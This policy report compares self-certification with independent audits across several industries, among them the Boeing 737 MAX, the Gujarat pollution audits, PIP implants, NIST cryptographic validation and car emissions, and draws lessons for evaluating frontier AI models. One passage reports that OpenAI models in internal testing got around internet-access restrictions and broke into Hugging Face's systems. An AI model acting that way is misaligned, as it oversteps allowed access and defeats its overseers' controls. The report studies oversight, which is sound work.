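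*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. The estimate is based on how audit fees grew at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, according to freewritings.law (2018), a legal blog. But some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls worked. Because they left the problems unfixed, their operating performance was an estimated $719 million lower, nearly twice the savings in audit fees. Their failure to disclose the weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

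Adding the two costs together would be wrong. The $935 million reflects a delay in bad news, which hurt people who bought overpriced shares but helped those who sold them. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, but it depends on an estimate of how many companies misreported, since nobody can directly observe a weakness that managers have hidden or missed. The estimate of savings is probably too low because it leaves out the staff time and software that companies would have needed to prepare for the auditor. GAO notes that companies struggle to separate these internal costs from other spending, and that compliance costs are proportionally higher for smaller companies.

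Companies exempt from the auditor's opinion are also smaller and usually have fewer accountants, so they might have had weaker controls under any rule. Comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line would be fairer, although companies near the line have a reason to stay under it. Outside auditors miss problems too. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that self-assessment lets real problems go unreported, because managers and auditors were judging the same thing.

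The study can't distinguish managers who hid a weakness from managers who never found it, although the two problems call for different remedies.

### Who pays for drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers allowed a comparison of harmful side effects, too few to determine whether funding affected those results.

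The reviewers found no difference between the two groups on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Industry studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Obviously sloppy work therefore does not explain the companies' favourable results. A company can run an excellent trial and still favour its own drug by comparing it with a weak rival, or by choosing a dose that makes the rival look bad. An AI developer could similarly pick an easy benchmark and run it without error.

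Companies have every reason to pay for large trials of their most promising drugs and drop the rest, so their trials should succeed more often even if nobody distorts anything. This explains part of the gap, but not why the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their results less often than in other studies, since the choice of drug doesn't affect how authors describe their results.

The comparison groups trials by who funded them, not by who ran them. Many industry-funded trials take place in hospitals that the company doesn't own, which makes them more like second-party evaluations. Hiring an outside group evidently doesn't remove the funder's influence, so AI developers that pay outside testers and set their terms could also influence the results.

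### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years, and other countries' regulators do the same. For a long time this seemed to work very well. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers and crash investigators deserve much of the credit for the safety record, but it shows that flying can be very safe even when regulators delegate heavily to manufacturers.

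In the years before the MAX, the FAA gave Boeing more control over the engineers authorised to act for the agency. Under the older system, these engineers dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under a programme that the FAA created in 2005 and fully implemented in 2009, Boeing appointed and managed them itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees became "authorized representatives", who were supposed to act for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them. They dealt with the agency's experts through Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

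The programme was meant for well-understood or low-risk designs, with the FAA keeping new and safety-critical ones for itself. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. (Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing certified 96% of the parts, which doesn't match these figures.)

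One delegated task was approving MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's new, larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process, according to an inspector general's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020).

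Boeing staff had spotted the main dangers years before the crashes. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, a representative asked whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that the issue broke no requirement and made only minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

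The company also controlled how the FAA saw the software. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

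On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same chain of events brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

People inside Boeing had asked the right questions, so a shortage of skill can't explain this failure. They often had no duty to pass their concerns to the FAA, and their company was under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't tie this pressure to any particular omission, and Insurance Journal notes that the undue pressure the inspector general had found at the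 time didn't relate directly to work on the MAX.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and they investigated only Boeing, not other manufacturers with similar powers. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the system in 2021, finding that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. The inspector general also found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An audit that only checked whether everyone followed the procedure could therefore have passed the MAX. The AI audits in the Illinois bill have a similar weakness.

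In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. They also argued that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own compliance correctly. In an earlier audit, an inspector general had found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of threats to critical systems.

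Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Brundage and colleagues explain that it limited manufacturers' power to certify their own safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers. It also lets the FAA impose larger fines on companies that put undue pressure on authorized staff, according to HSToday, a security news site. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million, a tiny sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that both included allegations of such pressure.

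The reforms reduced delegation but did not end it. After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the issuing of the certificate that each new MAX needs before it can fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. This is unusually close to the ideal experiment, because the maker and the regulator check nearly identical aircraft from the same factory. However, these checks cover individual aircraft, and the problem with MCAS was in the design.

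Two of the 14 recommendations the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made in 2021 were still open in June 2026. One is that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737.

A Senate Commerce Committee report found that Boeing inappropriately influenced even the simulator tests that the FAA ran itself while recertifying the MAX. These tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same issue that had troubled Boeing's test pilot in 2012.

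### Defence contractors and their cybersecurity

The US Defense Department also relied on its suppliers' word, and changed its policy after checking some of them. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. At first, a contractor that signed the contract was in effect declaring that it met the requirements, and hardly anyone checked.

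In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a small sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the requirements in place. Some had failed to enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Any competent company could have checked these basic protections for itself. The sample wasn't random, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all contractors fell short.

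The department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. The first version, published in 2020, would have required nearly all contractors to get an outside assessment. Smaller suppliers objected to the cost, and in 2021 the department reduced the programme to three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
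| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
| 3 | Sensitive information on the highest-priority programmes | The government |

The department still lets contractors assess themselves where a leak would do less damage. Even then, a senior official at the contractor must now take personal responsibility by affirming the result every year, which makes a false statement easier to punish.

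CMMC suggests that an agreed standard is not enough to make self-certification safe. The contractors had a list of 110 requirements, far more precise than anything AI developers have for dangerous capabilities, and some still falsely declared that they met it. A clear standard makes false declarations easier to expose if someone checks, but it offers little protection if a maker rigs the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

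The department began putting CMMC requirements into contracts in November 2025 and scheduled the wider use of outside assessment to begin a year later. It is too early to know whether outside assessors will reduce breaches. The first contractors to get certified will probably be those that already had the best security, so an early comparison of certified and uncertified companies would have the same selection problem as the extension cord comparison.

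## When does independent assessment fail?

Outside assessors have cleared polluting factories and fraudulent breast implants, so we can't assume that an outsider's verdict is more reliable than the maker's. Their failures usually have one of five causes: the company pays the assessor, the assessor sees too little, the assessor lacks the necessary skill, the rules cover too few cases, or nobody has to act on the findings.

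### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But these safeguards, like California's auditor rules, left the client paying the auditor.

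Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new system, in which each factory was randomly assigned an auditor who was paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

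Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), most of them only just. The colleges found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

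Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

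The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't determine how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the college staff might have started colluding with auditors in a longer one. The experiment also didn't compare auditors with factories reporting on themselves, so we know that outsiders chosen and paid by the company can be badly wrong, but not whether they are less accurate than the company itself.

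### Who pays AI evaluators, and who chooses them

An AI developer can put pressure on an evaluator without paying it anything, because the developer decides who gets to test the next model. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. His essay is openly hostile to the forum, but auditors in other industries would recognise these conflicts of interest.

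In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. It also calls for AI companies not to own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

These conditions would forbid deals like the crudest ones in Gujarat, where factories could make an auditor's payment depend on the report. They would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator and hiring it again. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to build a reputation for leniency even when no client asked them to be lenient.

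Two other proposals come closer to what worked there. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Either could pay evaluators the same amount whether their findings were good or bad news. But a common fund would leave much of the problem unsolved if each developer still picked its own evaluator.

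Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for AI than it was for pollution audits in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified firms that could do much the same job. Few organisations can test a model for, say, its ability to help build a biological weapon. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Repeat testing should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a saved copy of a model doesn't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do.

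### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

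PIP was certified by an outside notified body, the large German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Under the EU rules of the time, TÜV had to examine the design file, approve PIP's quality system and inspect the company periodically to check that it was following that system. The file described the correct gel. Mas later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

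TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP wasn't buying the approved gel.

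The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was negligent, with German courts rejecting patients' claims and French courts accepting some.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation closed much of this gap. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product or samples from the production line.

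An AI evaluator could make the same mistake as TÜV if it approved a developer's documents and testing procedures without checking that the released model was the one tested.

### What AI evaluators can see

Outside evaluators of AI often have "black-box" access, which means they can question the model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators get limited information about the model, often with no way to verify it, and have days instead of weeks to do the work. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation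 among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

Independent evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability when they have limited access to the model. An evaluator that can't turn off a model's safeguards, for example, may mistake a refusal for an inability. Too little time can also lead to false alarms, because the evaluator can't rerun a surprising test to check the result.

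The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, with minimal information about the model | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internals, with substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in capabilities |
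| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it, with comprehensive information | Step changes in capabilities, or releases that depend on the evaluation's result |

Deeper access creates risks for the developer and the public, because an evaluator might leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluator does, and supervised reading rooms. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, on how to give outsiders secure access.

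Some dangers don't show up in a finished model. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper by the research organisation GovAI, uses this incident to argue for embedding evaluators inside the developer. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. GovAI recommends that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious problems.

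Embedded evaluators would see much more than TÜV did on its announced visits, but they would spend months working alongside the people they were judging. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, auditors in Gujarat did become much more honest when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

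Access also doesn't guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes in its title. TÜV had access to PIP's factory for a decade but lacked a test that PIP would have failed. Before it arrives, an embedded evaluator should therefore decide which claims it will check, what records or experiments would disprove them, and what it will report if the company refuses to provide that evidence.

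### Evaluators who lack the skill

An honest evaluator with full access can still run a bad test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking them questions as a user would. Models now use tools and work on tasks for hours, so an evaluator who only asks questions will miss much of what they can do. OpenAI is right about this, though it has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models.

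The profession is also young. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper on AI assurance, still described it as an "emerging field" in July 2025. Accreditation, which the proposed clearinghouse would provide, could keep out incompetent evaluators, but it works best where there is an agreed method to examine them on, and many AI risks don't have one yet. It also can't make skilled evaluators honest, since many of Gujarat's audit firms submitted false readings even though they were certified.

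The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes a partial solution that doesn't require agreement on methods. Developers would bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. This would be expensive, and evaluators who share a blind spot would all miss the same problem. But when two competent groups reach opposite conclusions, readers learn that the test is unreliable, which they couldn't learn from a single certificate.

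### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of some hiring software, but leaves employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is covered. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

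The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if its output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside interviews and CVs can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and a rejected applicant has no practical way to check how much the score counted.

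In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The published audits probably give too favourable a picture, because an employer with bad results has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

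*Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on 16 interviews with experts and practitioners, found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle these questions among themselves. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

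In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cited the law as an example of a requirement that seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The center warns that badly designed assessment can miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

A similar problem arises with the most capable models where outside testing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which in practice lets the developer decide when they are appropriate. A better rule would depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has released a new model or whether the model scored above a set threshold on a published test. A regulator could require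 any company that claims an exemption to file its reasons, so that the regulator can at least count the exemptions and question the unusual ones.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Even a correct and well-publicised finding may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines whether AI companies respond to outside evaluators' findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models. The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

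Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no publicly documented response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it.

This is a demanding definition, and companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the findings. A developer might have fixed a weakness without announcing it, especially if the announcement would have helped attackers find it elsewhere. It might have discovered the problem before the evaluator did, or solved it in the next model through general improvements in training. Some findings may also have been wrong, and a company shouldn't change its model in response to a faulty test.

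Still, the figure is worrying. If, for illustration, companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 significant findings would still have had no proportionate response. Customers and regulators also can't rely on a fix that nobody outside the company can confirm.

The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. By contrast, Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity, and the factories with the most to fear from accurate audits were the ones that cut their pollution. Without that power, better audits might have documented the pollution without reducing it.

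Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. For example, a law could give a developer 30 days to fix a serious problem or explain in writing why it disagrees, and let a regulator restrict the model if the explanation is poor. Developers would reasonably want a way to appeal, because evaluators also make mistakes.

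Evaluators can do some of the follow-up without any new law. When a test exposes a problem, they can repeat it on the developer's next model and publish the result. A fix the developer hadn't announced would then show up as a better score, and the developer would get credit for it.

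## Where are tests run by the maker trusted, and why?

Some regulators have relied for decades on tests that makers run on their own products. In the United States, they do this for cryptographic algorithms, laboratory safety studies, car emissions and some children's products. The rules leave these makers much less freedom than an AI developer has, and the regulator has some way to catch false results.

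### Cryptographic algorithms

A cryptographic algorithm is a published mathematical procedure for a task such as encrypting a message or checking a signature. American federal agencies must use validated algorithms to protect sensitive information, so a company needs a validation certificate to sell them cryptographic products. NIST and the Canadian government have run the validation programme since 1995. It is probably the closest of any regulatory product test to an automated AI evaluation.

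Suppose a company has built a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string and always gives the same string for the same message. The laboratory sends NIST's server a list of the message lengths the product accepts. The server generates messages of those lengths, the laboratory runs them through the product and returns the strings, and the server checks whether they are correct. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes this as entirely "black-box" testing, because NIST never receives the product.

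The laboratory can't pick easy messages or accept a nearly correct answer. *ACVP Protocol* (Fussell, 2024) states that a set of test inputs expires after one use, so a company can't use an old set to get a new certificate. If the product gets a single item wrong, the company must fix the fault and the laboratory must resubmit answers for the whole set. The method also works for large volumes of tests. *First Commercial ACVP Testing with Regular Three-party Setup Completed*, from the testing laboratory atsec, reports a run of 3,529 sets of inputs on Apple phones, watches and other devices, in which Apple ran the tests and atsec dealt with NIST.

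In 2011 only third-party laboratories could do this work, but NIST now accredits companies' own laboratories too. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (December 2025) defines a first-party laboratory as one that belongs to the product's maker or is under common control with it, for example through ownership of more than 50% of the shares. The laboratory must still be "organizationally independent" of the maker.

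*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) requires a laboratory's testers, its manager and the person who signs the report to be independent of development. The laboratory must keep its testers physically and electronically separate from developers and anyone else who might unduly influence the outcome. Only laboratory staff may use the digital key that opens NIST's server. The laboratory's staff may still work for the maker, so the separation protects them from pressure by a project team with a deadline but doesn't remove the company's interest in passing.

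A laboratory also has to show that it can do the work before its results count. NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS* requires a laboratory to complete a full practice run for an algorithm on a demonstration server before testing that algorithm for real. Assessors also visit the laboratory, typically for two or three days. NIST estimates that a company's own laboratory needs about two to four months to complete most of this process. Afterwards, NIST treats every submission as a further test of the laboratory's competence and can suspend the laboratory for substantial errors.

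The laboratory must keep its test records, including the output of its test software, for at least five years. It records the hardware and software used in each test and logs everyone who had access to the product. It must also be able to reproduce the results on a current version.

These records matter because the server can't tell which program produced the answers. A dishonest laboratory could run the inputs through a correct free program instead of the company's faulty one, and every answer would be right. Fresh inputs don't prevent this, since any correct program can work out the answers. But the company would usually gain little from cheating this way, because it could put the correct program in its product. The temptation is greater if the fault is in a chip that the company has already manufactured. An AI developer with a dangerous model is more like the chipmaker, because it can't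 easily swap in a safe model that is just as capable.

### Why outside laboratories still test the whole module

An algorithm certificate shows that the product computed correctly on the inputs it received, not that it is secure. A program can encrypt correctly and still leave the key where an attacker can read it. NIST therefore requires a separate validation of the cryptographic module, the hardware or software that contains the algorithms and protects the keys. A company's own laboratory can't do module testing, even if it has tested algorithms well.

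Some old figures suggest why algorithms and modules are treated differently. NIST's 2011 handout *ITL’s Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)* reports that 8% of the algorithms makers brought in for testing had security flaws, which they corrected during the process. The matching handout, *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, gives a figure of 61% for modules. Outside laboratories did all the testing in both programmes at the time, so the figures don't show whether makers would have reported honestly. They do suggest that companies find it much easier to get the mathematics right than to build a secure product around it. NIST's server would also catch a wrong calculation whoever ran the test, whereas some module flaws are found only when a person reads the source code or the documentation.

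Outside testing is slow, though. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and validating a module has recently taken up to two years, while software companies release new versions every few weeks or months. It attributes the delays to limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documentation. NIST is automating the submissions and part of the review, but outside laboratories will still gather the evidence. The project team also expects to need a human reviewer to catch errors such as a network switch submitted as a software module.

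NIST's treatment of random numbers is especially relevant to AI. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, and NIST's server can automatically run statistical tests on numbers from a product's random source. But numbers can pass those tests and still be predictable to someone who knows how the source works, so people also review the argument for why the source is unpredictable. Moore and colleagues note that NIST does not accredit makers' own laboratories for this work. They don't give a reason, but a likely one is that the work requires human judgement. NIST relies on makers' laboratories where a computer can check every answer, but has not extended this to random sources, where the testing is only partly automatic.

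### Safety studies and Good Laboratory Practice

Finding out whether a chemical causes cancer can take two years and hundreds of rats, so a drug or pesticide regulator can't send a company new questions and check the answers the same day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore relies on safety studies that makers run or pay for, and on rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) that govern how laboratories conduct and report them.

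These rules came after inspectors found serious problems in the 1970s, including one of the largest known frauds in safety testing. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a private company in Illinois, carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all the tests done in private American laboratories. Wild rats got into its animal rooms and bred with the laboratory's rats. Staff left dead rats to decompose until nobody could examine the tissue, and replaced others with live animals without recording the change. A laboratory assistant later testified that he watched his superior make up body weights "out of his head" to fill gaps in a report.

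IBT was a separate company, but its clients paid for the studies and could influence what it wrote. In 1975 Monsanto, its largest customer, objected to a draft that called a Monsanto industrial chemical "slightly tumorigenic". IBT changed the wording to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". The FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies in 1976 and began to look at the others. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud. One of them had worked for Monsanto before and after his time at IBT.

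The FDA issued its GLP rules in December 1978, and they took effect the following June. The Environmental Protection Agency announced similar standards for tests of pesticides and toxic substances after learning of the allegations against IBT (EPA, 1983).

Under GLP, the laboratory writes a protocol before the study starts and puts one study director in charge. Staff date and sign the raw data as they record it, and when they correct an entry, they leave the original legible and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, whose members can't work on the study, inspects it while it is under way and checks the final report against the raw data. The laboratory archives the data so that someone else can reconstruct the study years later. The FDA regularly inspects laboratories and audits their data, and it won't consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection.

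The FDA's rules normally let a laboratory keep its quality unit's findings private. If every criticism went straight to the regulator, the unit would probably write fewer of them. But privacy can also keep a regulator from learning about problems, as when Boeing staff's warnings about MCAS never reached the FAA. The arrangement is reasonable only if the regulator can examine the underlying data itself.

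GLP would have made much of IBT's fraud harder, because an invented body weight has no original record behind it. But the rules are meant to show that a laboratory accurately documented what it did, and they don't guarantee that the science is correct, according to a commercial guide by IntuitionLabs. A company could choose too low a dose and document the study perfectly. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, argues that after frauds at IBT and another contractor, Craven Labs, governments should have set up independent testing instead of promoting a quality management system. This argument is stronger for biased study designs, which GLP does little to prevent, than for fraud, since the pollution auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders and still invented readings.

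Inspectors also have to look at the right records. Chromatography Online (2025) describes Able Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs that went bankrupt in 2005. Its managers threatened to fire analysts if a batch failed, and the analysts falsified their data. FDA inspectors read the paper records, which looked adequate, and didn't examine the electronic ones. A whistleblower exposed the fraud. These were manufacturing tests, which fall under different rules from GLP, but an inspector who read an AI developer's summary and never opened the logs could make the same mistake.

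### Car emissions

American carmakers can certify for themselves that their cars meet safety standards, but the EPA must certify that a model meets pollution standards before they can sell it. The carmakers still run most of the tests for that certification.

The EPA prescribes the test in detail. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers, while instruments measure the exhaust. The maker sends the results to the EPA, which can call in the car and run its own test at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. If the EPA runs its own test, that result becomes the official one. For fuel economy, which carmakers measure on the same kind of rollers, the EPA says it checks about 15–20% of results with its own tests.

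The checks continue after sale. Carmakers have to borrow cars from ordinary owners and test them, some after at least 10,000 miles and others after at least 50,000. Bad results can lead to more testing and eventually a recall. The EPA also tests some owners' cars itself. So a company that carefully prepares a prototype for the first test also has to consider how ordinary cars from the same production line will perform years later.

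In 2012 the EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory ran its own test of a Hyundai Elantra, got results that didn't match the company's, and widened its investigation to other models. Laboratories test cars on rollers, whose resistance has to be set beforehand. The maker works out the setting by letting the car coast on a track and measuring how quickly it slows down. The government alleged that Hyundai and Kia, two South Korean carmakers in the same group, had picked favourable results from a large number of tests instead of using the average. The companies blamed procedural errors.

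Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel-economy ratings of most of their recent models, usually by one or two miles per gallon. Under a 2014 settlement covering about 1.2 million cars, they paid a $100 million penalty, gave up emissions credits worth more than $200 million, and had to set up a separate group to oversee certification.

The roller test gave the companies very little freedom, but it depended on a number they had measured themselves beforehand. If the EPA had accepted that number and repeated only the roller test, it would have reproduced the error. Similarly, suppose an AI developer makes little effort to elicit a model's capabilities and reports a low score. An outsider who reran the test with the developer's prompts, tools and budget would get the same low score, and might wrongly take this as confirmation.

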